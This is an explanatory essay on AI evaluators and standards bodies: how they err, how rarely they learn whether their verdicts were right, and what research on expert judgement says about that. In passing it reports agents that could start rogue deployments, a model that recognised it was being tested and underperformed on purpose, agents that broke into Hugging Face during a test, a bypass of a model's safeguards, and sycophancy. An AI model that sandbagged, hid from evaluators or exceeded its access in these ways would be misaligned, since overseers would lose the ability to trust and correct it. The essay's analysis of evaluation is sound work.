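# Failures of AI evaluators and standards bodies, and the feedback they receive

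## Who evaluates AI systems, and what counts as a failure?

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system, or the practices of the company that builds it, and reports a judgement on questions such as how well the system performs, what harm it could do, and whether its safeguards work. Developers test their own models before release, and a small group of outside specialists also tests some of them. Companies use the results to decide whether to launch a product, governments to decide whether to buy or restrict it, and insurers to set premiums.

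AI evaluators can be wrong. A roofer hears from the customer when a roof leaks, but an evaluator who passes a dangerous model may not learn of the mistake for years, and one who condemns a harmless model may never learn of it. How much to trust evaluators depends on how often they err and whether they find out.

Demand for outside evaluators grew from distrust of self-assessment. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessors can also help developers by checking their tests, studying the same question with different methods, or supplying expertise the developers lack.

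### The evaluators and what they produce

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used and monitored them. METR asked whether the companies' agents could operate on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission (a "rogue deployment"), whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. The companies could drop out silently and redact their own information, but they had no right to approve the final text. METR relies mostly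 on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models.

Apollo Research tests for scheming, which means a model covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. It developed under a non-profit sponsor, but Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission), with investors and a monitoring product to sell. That makes it a commercial contractor. Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early version of its model Claude Opus 4. Apollo advised against deploying that version inside or outside the company, according to Anthropic's May 2025 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release). Most of the verdicts listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* are milder. Other contractors, such as HackerOne, run programmes through which independent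 researchers submit flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a HackerOne programme for reporting ways around the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do similar work for their governments. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, would try to sabotage safety research. In July 2026, the two institutes jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They published scores, including 32% on a test of writing attack code, and judged that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it access to the network. CAISI also has an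 agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for US agencies, to support evaluation during procurement, according to NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI.

Benchmark makers produce fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, and publishes the share that each model solves. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, the attack-code test on which Kimi K3 scored 32%. Developers quote these scores when they launch a model, customers compare them, and other evaluators use them in broader assessments.

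An auditor is an evaluator who checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard and gives an opinion on whether they meet it. The likely readers of that opinion are boards, investors, insurers and regulators. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out significant deception. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest level, and they think the top two levels are not yet feasible. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the non-profit AVERI to promote such audits (Fortune, 2026).

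Standards bodies write the technical rules that other people use to build, test or certify products, but do no testing themselves. In 2023, the international bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside an organisation, and NIST issued a voluntary framework for AI risk. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC write standards in support of the EU's AI Act, and a product that follows one can be legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found few standards to follow for testing the most advanced models. It noted that assessors designed their studies in different ways, which made the results hard to compare.

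### Misses and false alarms

A miss occurs when an evaluator judges a dangerous system "safe" or a capable one "not capable". This can happen through bad luck alone. UK AISI / CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. An evaluator who had run it once and checked only whether it finished would probably have reported that it could not complete the attack. Even with ten attempts, an evaluator would have about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of seeing no successes from a model that succeeds 10% of the time.

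Evaluators can also miss a problem if a model recognizes that it is being tested and changes its behavior. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In September 2025, Apollo Research reported strong evaluation awareness in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with evidence that the model deliberately underperformed.

A false alarm is a judgment that a system is dangerous or capable when it is not. The best-documented recent candidate is disputed. On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 eighteen days after imposing them. Anthropic argued that the finding had exposed no special danger. It reported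 that less capable models found the same software vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the one demonstration of an attack.

That comparison is the right one to make, since a danger shared by every available tool is a poor reason to withdraw a single product. However, both the comparison and the statement that CAISI found the safeguards extraordinarily strong come from Anthropic, which had lost the use of its models. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government acted because it feared hostile actors would bypass the safeguards, and quotes no official who called the controls a mistake. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The lifting of the controls therefore proves little about whether the original alarm was justified.

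How far a verdict can be trusted depends on the test's error rates and on how common dangerous models are. Suppose evaluators test 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the other 190. It therefore flags 27 models, of which 8 are dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 19 (false alarms) | 27 |
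| Passed | 2 (misses) | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

A pass is fairly good news. Of the 173 models that pass, 2 are dangerous, about 1 in 87, against 1 in 20 before the test. A flag is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 19 of the 27 flagged models, or 70%, are harmless. The test has a low error rate on harmless models, but there are nineteen times as many of them. In general, let *p* be the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *f* the share of harmless models that it flags. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is then

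*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

which here comes to 0.04 / 0.135, or 30%.

If 100 of the 200 models are dangerous instead, the same test flags 80 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones, so 89% of its alarms are right. But 20 of the 110 models that pass are dangerous, nearly one in five. Its alarms are now much more reliable than before, and its passes much less so. An official who knows a test's error rates still needs an estimate of *p* to tell what a verdict means, and for dangerous AI models that estimate is mostly guesswork.

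Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. In the original example, the test classifies 179 of the 200 models correctly, but calling every model safe without testing any of them would be correct for 190.

Evaluators can trade one error for the other by moving the cut-off. A stricter test that caught 9 of the 10 dangerous models but flagged 20% of the harmless ones would halve the misses and double the false alarms, from 19 to 38. Anthropic made this kind of trade when it set the filters on Fable 5 to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much harm each error does, which test results can't determine. An evaluator can also avoid both errors by declining to give a verdict, as Apollo Research did in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, but this leaves whoever has to decide without help.

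### Wrong measures, harmful tests and late verdicts

A test can run without errors and still lack construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures what it claims to measure. According to the Frontier Model Forum, questions about pathogens may capture general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, and hacking contests may reward solving puzzles rather than breaking into real systems. The two institutes acknowledge that the simulated network Kimi K3 attacked has a similar limit, because nobody defends it and nothing happens to an attacker who sets off an alert. Evaluators have also found errors in benchmarks, such as wrong answer keys. These faults can bias a verdict in either direction, and repeating the test doesn't fix them.

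Testing can itself do harm. Anthropic published about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment in which a model believed that a fictional food company was involved in its training. The transcripts ended up in the training data of Claude Opus 4, and an early version of that model sometimes repeated the fiction as fact. Anthropic had to train the model to stop doing this, and it could no longer rely on related tests for that model. Tests can also harm outsiders. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability.

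That break-in also shows a problem with timing, since outside testers often receive a model when it is nearly finished. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. Apollo would gain work from such an arrangement, but its point about timing holds regardless.

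Whether a verdict is late depends on the decision it is meant to inform. The assessment of Kimi K3 came out on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released the model and four days before it planned to publish the weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. The assessment was too late to inform the release, but it could still inform the decision to publish the weights, which nobody can reverse. A verdict can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems. Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 concerned an early version, and Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the model it released.

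Standards also run late. The European standards for the AI Act have fallen behind the law's timetable. In the Fable 5 case, companies and officials had no agreed scale for the severity of a bypass. Anthropic described a draft scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, only on the day the controls ended. Under the draft, any bypass that offers no more than weaker models already do would score low for added capability, which would have favoured Anthropic's side of the argument.

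### What feedback requires

Feedback is information about an outcome that reaches the evaluator and shows whether their judgement was right. Errors with serious consequences do not automatically produce it. The outcome has to occur, someone has to be able to observe it and connect it with the judgement, and the news has to reach the evaluator and affect their methods, income or reputation.

Evaluators often can't learn whether a verdict was right, because people act on it. In the earlier example of 200 models, suppose developers hold back all 27 that the test flagged. Neither the 8 dangerous models nor the 19 harmless ones do any harm, so the evaluator can't tell them apart by what happens. Only the 173 models that passed are released. An evaluator who learned the truth about every one of those would count 171 successes, nearly 99%, and still know nothing about the false alarms. Fable 5 was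 unusual because it was already on the market when the alarm came, and Anthropic could try the same technique on other models. Even then, the comparison tested the reasoning behind the alarm, and nobody could observe what attackers would have done in those eighteen days.

Even when an outcome occurs, it may stay hidden. A criminal who uses a model to write attack code has no reason to disclose it, and the developer holds the records of what the model did. The system may also have changed since the test. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors access to reassess them, so a later failure is not necessarily evidence about the version that passed.

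The last step, getting feedback from the observer to the evaluator, can fail even when everyone behaves well. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic agreed that the behaviour was worrying, changed the model and published Apollo's findings, which by its account largely matched its own observations. This was a good use of an evaluation, but it gave Apollo little feedback because the version it had warned about was never released. Anthropic's agreement was limited confirmation, since two evaluators may make the same mistake, particularly when both rely on artificial scenarios. Evaluators also need a reason to act on feedback. One that learns it missed a problem but loses no work or standing has less reason to change its test than one whose next contract depends on it.

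## When does experience make an expert accurate?

Feedback can teach an expert something only if there is a pattern to learn. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on this in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), after careers on opposite sides of the debate about expert intuition. Klein studied fire commanders and nurses and admired their judgement, while Kahneman ran experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong. They report that they expected to disagree on many issues but agreed most of the time.

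Kahneman and Klein (2009) treat intuition as recognition. An experienced nurse sees that a baby is ill much as a small child sees that an animal is a dog, by matching something in the situation to a pattern in memory. Such recognition is reliable only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

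Fire commanders can learn from experience because a burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses. Experience probably can't teach traders to predict a share price from public information, because the price would already reflect any information that predicted it. An environment can be regular enough to learn from and still be uncertain. Good poker players, for example, often lose hands they played correctly, and their skill shows only over many hands.

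### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein hold that people cannot tell by introspection whether a judgement came from real skill or from a mental shortcut. Both kinds of judgement come to mind quickly and can feel right. Confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, whatever its quality, so several weak reports that repeat each other can make someone very sure. Kahneman and Tversky had already argued in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973) that people ignore the reliability of evidence when they predict intuitively. More evidence of the same sort may make them more overconfident. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which subjects read a case study in stages, and the gap between their confidence and their accuracy grew as they read more.

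As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training through field tests and interviews. After each assessment, he was convinced that he knew how the candidate would do. The officer school then sent back statistics showing that the assessments had almost no predictive value. This feedback was accurate and it reached him, but he was just as confident about the next candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity.

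Overconfident people also pass up help. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, asked participants to judge from five cues whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did, and they were less accurate than it was.

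Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually refuse to give judgements outside their own field, and attribute this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. But an outsider has to know that a profession works under those conditions before giving any weight to its members' confidence. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise looking at the environment and at the expert's history of learning in it.

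### Which professions learn

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. Those who found experts flawed had looked mainly at people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Those who found them impressive had looked at fields such as physics, where the object of study holds still. Kahneman and Klein summarise how he sorted the professions:

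| Experts performed well | Experts performed poorly | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock, soil and grain judges | Stockbrokers | Nurses |
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists | Physicians |
| Test pilots, chess masters | College admissions officers, personnel selectors | Auditors |
| Accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters | Court judges, intelligence analysts | |

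Shanteau associated good performance with features that included predictable outcomes, ample experience and good feedback. These tend to occur together, so the comparison can't show how much each one matters. Stockbrokers performed poorly even though they see prices every day and have customers who can take their money elsewhere, presumably because short-term price changes are close to unpredictable. Feedback and market pressure don't produce skill when there is nothing to learn. Clinical psychologists also performed poorly, but their difficulty is different, since they may never find out for certain whether a patient had the condition they diagnosed.

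The mixed column is the most relevant to people who check others' work. According to Shanteau, auditors can be expert with "hard" data such as accounts receivable but much weaker with "soft" data such as signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. It encourages overconfidence, because experts who are often right about one task have good reason to feel competent and get no obvious signal when they move to a task they lack the skill for.

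People can learn the wrong lesson even from plentiful feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" when it provides accurate and timely feedback and "wicked" when feedback is missing or misleading. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) describes how people in wicked environments can become confident in responses that are quite inaccurate. His best-known example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were clear. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the people whose illness he predicted, and each outcome seemed to confirm his skill.

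*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made the distinction more exact by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases the person must later judge. The environment is kind if the two sets match or differ only through random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically. For instance, a manager who hires people based on a test never sees how those with low scores would have done the job. The pool of applicants may also change without the manager noticing, so that a test that used to work stops working. Or the manager may give new recruits excellent mentors, which improves their performance regardless of how good the test is.

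Noise and systematic mismatch are worth separating because they need different remedies. More cases will average out noise but may do nothing to correct a systematic mismatch, so a manager with thirty years of hiring experience can be as wrong as one with three years, while being much more confident.

### Weather, patients and politics

Weather forecasting meets both conditions about as well as any profession. Pressure, wind and the weather elsewhere are useful cues, and a forecaster who gives a chance of rain for the next 24 hours learns the outcome a day later and repeats this for years. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed US programmes in which forecasters stated probabilities, and concluded that they could do this reliably. When the forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time, according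 to Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*. People in general are typically right about 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure of a prediction.

This match between stated probability and observed frequency is called calibration, and a forecaster can achieve it without being useful. Suppose it rains on 60 of 200 days. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Another forecaster says "90%" on 50 days, of which 45 are wet, and "10%" on the other 150, of which 15 are wet. This forecaster is equally well calibrated and far more useful, because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that US National Weather Service rain forecasts were relatively well calibrated and skilful, but somewhat lacking in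 their ability to distinguish wet days from dry ones.

Stewart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that weather forecasters' temperature and precipitation forecasts were highly accurate, and better than those of an operational forecasting model. Forecasters are less successful with hail. They also show that confidence can become informative, because they have learned from thousands of checked forecasts how often an event they call 90% likely actually happens.

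Clinical prediction looks very different. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information that the judges had, but they predicted better in almost every case.

One reason is that people are inconsistent and may judge the same case differently on different days. Lewis Goldberg showed in a 1970 study how much this reduces accuracy. He gave 29 clinicians the personality-test profiles of patients, drawn from a set of 861, and asked them to say whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. He then used regression to estimate how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, which produced a formula imitating that clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost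 always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they weighted the scales the same way every time.

The largest comparison that Kahneman and Klein cite is more favourable to the clinicians than Meehl's. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, while 65 showed no difference. The clinicians therefore did at least as well as the formula in slightly more than half of the studies, but they did better in only 6%, and a formula is usually cheaper.

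Kahneman and Klein reject the conclusion that clinicians are inept, because the tasks were noisy or complex and the formulas were often wrong too. They say none of the studies showed clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula had found. Formulas do better because they detect weak cues and use them consistently. Building a formula requires a measurable outcome and a stock of similar past cases, so a field without these can't simply replace its experts with statistics.

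Political forecasting may offer even less to learn. Philip Tetlock collected experts' long-range forecasts of strategic and economic events and compared them with forecasts from untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein report that after fifteen years the experts had shown no superiority, while Larrick and Feiler describe them as marginally better than novices. The experts' education and experience gave them little or no advantage.

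Kahneman and Klein infer that long-range political forecasting is impossible because history depends on accidents, such as the sex of the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Tetlock's comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. Long-range political forecasters, like people who forecast AI decades ahead, also get late and ambiguous feedback. Experts who never learn which of their forecasts failed might do no better than novices even if the events were partly predictable. The result shows that this kind of experience did not make experts accurate, but not whether the cause was unpredictable events or poor feedback.

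### How an assessor can succeed without skill

A judge without skill often doesn't notice a run of failures. Einhorn and Hogarth's *Confidence in Judgment* (1978) attributes this to the judge's own decisions, which determine which outcomes the judge sees and can also change those outcomes.

Suppose that 100 people apply for a training course, and that half of them would succeed in the job without training. An assessor with no skill accepts 20 at random. On average, 10 of the 20 accepted and 40 of the 80 rejected would succeed without training.

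| | Would succeed unaided | Would fail unaided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rejected | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The 20 then take the course, which reduces the number who fail from 10 to 5. The assessor sees 15 of the 20 succeed, a rate of 75%, and may reasonably feel like a good judge of character. The 40 good candidates whom the assessor turned away have gone elsewhere, and nobody tells the assessor if they do well.

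In general, let *h* be the share of accepted candidates who would succeed unaided, and *r* the share of the others whom training rescues. The success rate that the assessor observes is

*h* + *r*(1 − *h*)

which here is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. Skill lies in the difference between *h* and the share of good candidates among all applicants, and here that difference is zero. The observed rate can even rank assessors in the wrong order. One who has a real eye for talent, with an *h* of 70%, but sends people to a useless course will see 70% succeed. One who chooses worse than chance, with an *h* of 30%, will see 65% if the course rescues half of the rest. On success rates alone, the first assessor looks worse than the one who picked at random and only slightly better than the one who picked badly.

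More experience does not correct the mistake. After ten more rounds, the assessor will have seen about 150 more successes in 200 cases, which strengthens the evidence for the 75% success rate but adds no evidence of their own skill.

Following up the rejected candidates would help, but it wouldn't separate the assessor's skill from the effect of the course. If the rejected candidates get no training, half of them succeed, compared with three quarters of those accepted. The assessor could cite the difference of 25 percentage points as evidence of skill, even though the course produced all of it. A fair test needs to treat both groups alike, for example by letting some rejected candidates take the course. Their success rate would also be 75%, so the assessor would no longer appear to have any skill.

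Organisations rarely run that test, because it means admitting people they expect to fail. They have even more reason to avoid it when a wrong acceptance can injure someone. The same confusion arises when someone acts on a case after it has been judged, because the action can hide a mistake. For example, a developer's safeguards may prevent harm from an AI model that an evaluator wrongly passed.

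### What firefighters and nurses know

The strongest evidence against a general distrust of experts comes from Klein's side. In the 1980s he and his colleagues studied how fire commanders make good decisions under time pressure. A commander usually thought of only one option, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. The commander drew that option from more than a decade of real and imagined fires, then pictured carrying it out to see whether it would work. If it had a flaw, the commander altered it, and turned to another option only if that failed.

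Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. The researchers questioned them about particular incidents and drew out a range of cues, some of which had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and built a training programme on them.

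These cases make it hard to generalise Meehl's results to all experts. They also show that an expert's inability to explain a judgement is weak evidence against it, since a hospital that had insisted on explanations would have ignored the nurses. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) offers similar evidence from two experiments, in which intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well.

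These cases still fit the two conditions. Sick babies and burning houses give valid cues, and the people responding usually learn the result quickly. A commander facing a fire in a skyscraper whose heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged has had no chance to learn from similar fires. Kahneman and Klein expect the commander's intuition to fail there.

Researchers in the two traditions also judge experts against different standards. Those in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinion, backed by some evidence of success, and compare them with less able practitioners. Meehl compared clinicians with a formula. A nurse could be far better than a novice and still do worse than a well-made formula, so the two literatures conflict less than their tone suggests. Relying on colleagues' opinions is reasonable where everyone can see the outcome, such as whether a fire spread.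 It would be much less reassuring in a profession whose members never see outcomes, because the colleagues have no better information than the expert.

### Experts who reason from explicit models

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but many experts don't rely on it. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge of a new design without having seen similar bridges fail. Larrick and Feiler note more generally that people learn collectively. Medical students start from the results of thousands of studies, and pilots can use simulators to practise for emergencies that few of them will ever face in the air.

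This amendment is important because it means that an expert with no personal record of checked judgements may still deserve trust, provided that somebody has tested the model the expert uses and that it applies to the case. The field, rather than each expert, now needs the feedback. Even an expert with a short career can then benefit from far more feedback than one person could gather, including results from deliberate experiments, which can supply the comparison group that ordinary practice lacks.

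The amendment also creates a risk that intuition doesn't have in the same form, because everyone who uses a bad model makes the same mistake. Doctors bled their patients for centuries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, much of the finance industry used a formula called the Gaussian copula to estimate how likely different investments were to fail together, and the formula didn't account for how falling house prices could drag down a whole section of the market. The experts' agreement in these cases showed only that they had learned the same thing. Analysis also produces its own kinds of error. Hogarth notes that people reasoning deliberately may not know the right rule or may misapply it, and a misplaced decimal point can do more damage than a vague hunch.

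Feedback also does not reliably correct a mistaken idea of how a problem works. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020) gave laboratory subjects a problem that required combining new evidence with a base rate, which is how common something is before any evidence comes in. Most subjects neglected the base rate at first, like someone who treats a flag in the earlier example of 200 models as near-proof of danger. They learned slowly and only partially over 200 rounds of feedback, even though a simple task with an answer every round is far easier to learn from than most professional work.

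## How does an AI evaluator learn whether a verdict was right?

The subjects in that experiment saw an answer after every round, but AI evaluators seldom do. Suppose an evaluator has a few days to test whether a new model would help a novice break into a company's computers. This deadline is realistic, since Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). The evaluator reports that the model gives little help, and the developer releases it. The verdict is right if novices who use the model over the next year are hardly more dangerous than they would have been without it, but probably nobody will measure that.

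A software engineer who breaks a shop's payment page hears about it within hours, because customers can't pay. An insurer that covers 10,000 houses and expects 50 fires a year has good reason to doubt the estimate if 90 burn, since chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 14. Bug-bounty hunters, who are paid for reporting security flaws, send a company the steps that trigger a flaw. If the company's engineers repeat the steps and can't trigger it, the hunter isn't paid.

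| | A typical mistake | Who notices | How soon | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | A page that crashes | Customers | Hours or days | The employer, in lost sales |
| Insurer | Premiums too low for the claims | The insurer | About a year | The insurer |
| Bug-bounty hunter | A reported flaw that doesn't work | The company's engineers | Days or weeks | The hunter, in unpaid work |
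| AI evaluator | A pass for a model that helps criminals | Perhaps nobody | Perhaps never | Mostly the victims |

These other professions also get incomplete feedback. The engineer may not learn of a security hole until someone exploits it, the insurer learns little about floods that come once a century, and the hunter doesn't learn of the flaws he or she overlooked. But many of the mistakes in each profession show up quickly and cost the person or their employer money, while the evaluator who passed the model gets no comparable feedback.

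### Where the evidence gets lost

If the evaluator had raised an alarm and the developer had withheld the model, there would be no outcome to learn from, as in the earlier example of 200 models. Developers often take a less drastic step, such as adding a filter, which can make it just as hard to tell whether the alarm was justified.

Suppose an evaluator predicts that an unfiltered model would contribute to 100 attacks a year. The developer adds a filter, and investigators later trace five attacks to the model. The warning may have been right and the filter stopped 95 attacks, or the evaluator may have exaggerated twentyfold and the filter stopped none. The public sees five attacks either way. Only the developer has the log of blocked requests, which would help to tell these possibilities apart, although it would also contain requests from students, researchers and people who could never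 have carried out an attack.

The developer holds most of the other evidence as well. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), writing for OpenAI, acknowledge in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations between users and models. Privacy is a good reason for this, but it means that outside evaluators can't check their verdicts against real use, while the developer, which has the data, also has a product to sell. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that relies on non-public information.

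Meanwhile, the model changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT. Harm caused by the fourth update would be weak evidence about whether a verdict on the original model was right. An evaluator could repeat the old test on both versions, but would need access to a model that the developer has already replaced. Charnock and colleagues list such stable access among the conditions for independent replication. Users also find new uses for a model and connect it to new tools, so a test that covered last year's uses well may no longer be adequate.

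Some harm is also too gradual or too diffuse for anyone to trace. A person who slowly becomes dependent on a flattering chatbot may not realize that anything has happened, whereas a company whose computers go down knows to look for a cause. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. If one in 10,000 of them had a mental-health emergency in a given week for unrelated reasons, that would be 50,000 emergencies. A model that raised the rate by 1% would add 500 more, and no individual case would show whether the model had caused it. Detecting the increase would require comparing these users with similar people who used a different model or none.

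### What thirty quiet releases prove

If thirty models have passed an evaluator's test and none has caused a disaster, that is some evidence that the verdicts were right, but it is weaker than it seems.

Let *m* be the miss rate, here the chance that a model which passed turns out to be dangerous and causes a disaster. If releases are independent, the chance of *n* releases without a disaster is (1 − *m*) to the power *n*. The largest miss rate reasonably compatible with a clean record, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

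(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their new keyhole operations had no complications. Drug safety specialists use it too. According to the formula in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a side effect that nobody saw in a trial of 3,000 patients could still affect one patient in 1,000.

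After thirty releases without a disaster, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/30, or 10%, on the share of an evaluator's passes that lead to disaster (the exact figure is 9.5%). An evaluator whose passes led to disaster one time in twenty would still have about a 21% chance of a clean record after thirty releases. A weather forecaster who goes 365 days without missing a storm can bound the daily miss rate at 3/365, or 0.8%. The AI evaluator would need about 300 releases without a disaster to get its bound below 1%, which would take a decade at thirty releases a year.

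These bounds assume that the outcomes are independent, meaning that one release going well doesn't change the chance that the next will. For AI models the assumption is poor. Many releases are successive versions of the same model, and evaluators reuse their tests, so a single blind spot can affect all of them. Suppose the thirty releases belong to six families whose members would succeed or fail together. Then there have been only six trials, and the bound rises from under 10% to 39%. Weather isn't independent from one day to the next either, but even if only every third forecast counted as a separate trial, the forecaster's bound would be about 2.5%.

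The calculation also assumes that every miss leads to a disaster and that someone traces the disaster to the model. If that happens for only one miss in five, thirty releases with no disaster traced to them are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 50%, since a fifth of 50% is the 10% upper limit calculated from the record. The one-in-five figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one.

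But treating an upper bound as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper limits to be conservative may backfire when the number goes into a further calculation. An official who took 10% as the actual miss rate would expect three disasters from thirty models and could ban them all, even if every one was harmless. The article recommends combining the record with prior knowledge instead. Without such knowledge, the estimate depends on an arbitrary starting point. If every miss rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely beforehand, the estimate after thirty quiet releases is 1/32, or 3.1%. Another common starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that. Doctors assessing a drug or surgery can draw on similar treatments, but prior knowledge about AI disasters consists largely of expert opinion, whose accuracy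 is itself in question.

### Forecasting behaviour that happens every day

Evaluators can get feedback much faster by predicting common, minor misbehavior rather than disasters. In ordinary use, a model misbehaves this way thousands of times a day, and its developer can count these incidents. In 2025, OpenAI began publishing work on tests built from real conversations, and its fullest study followed in June 2026.

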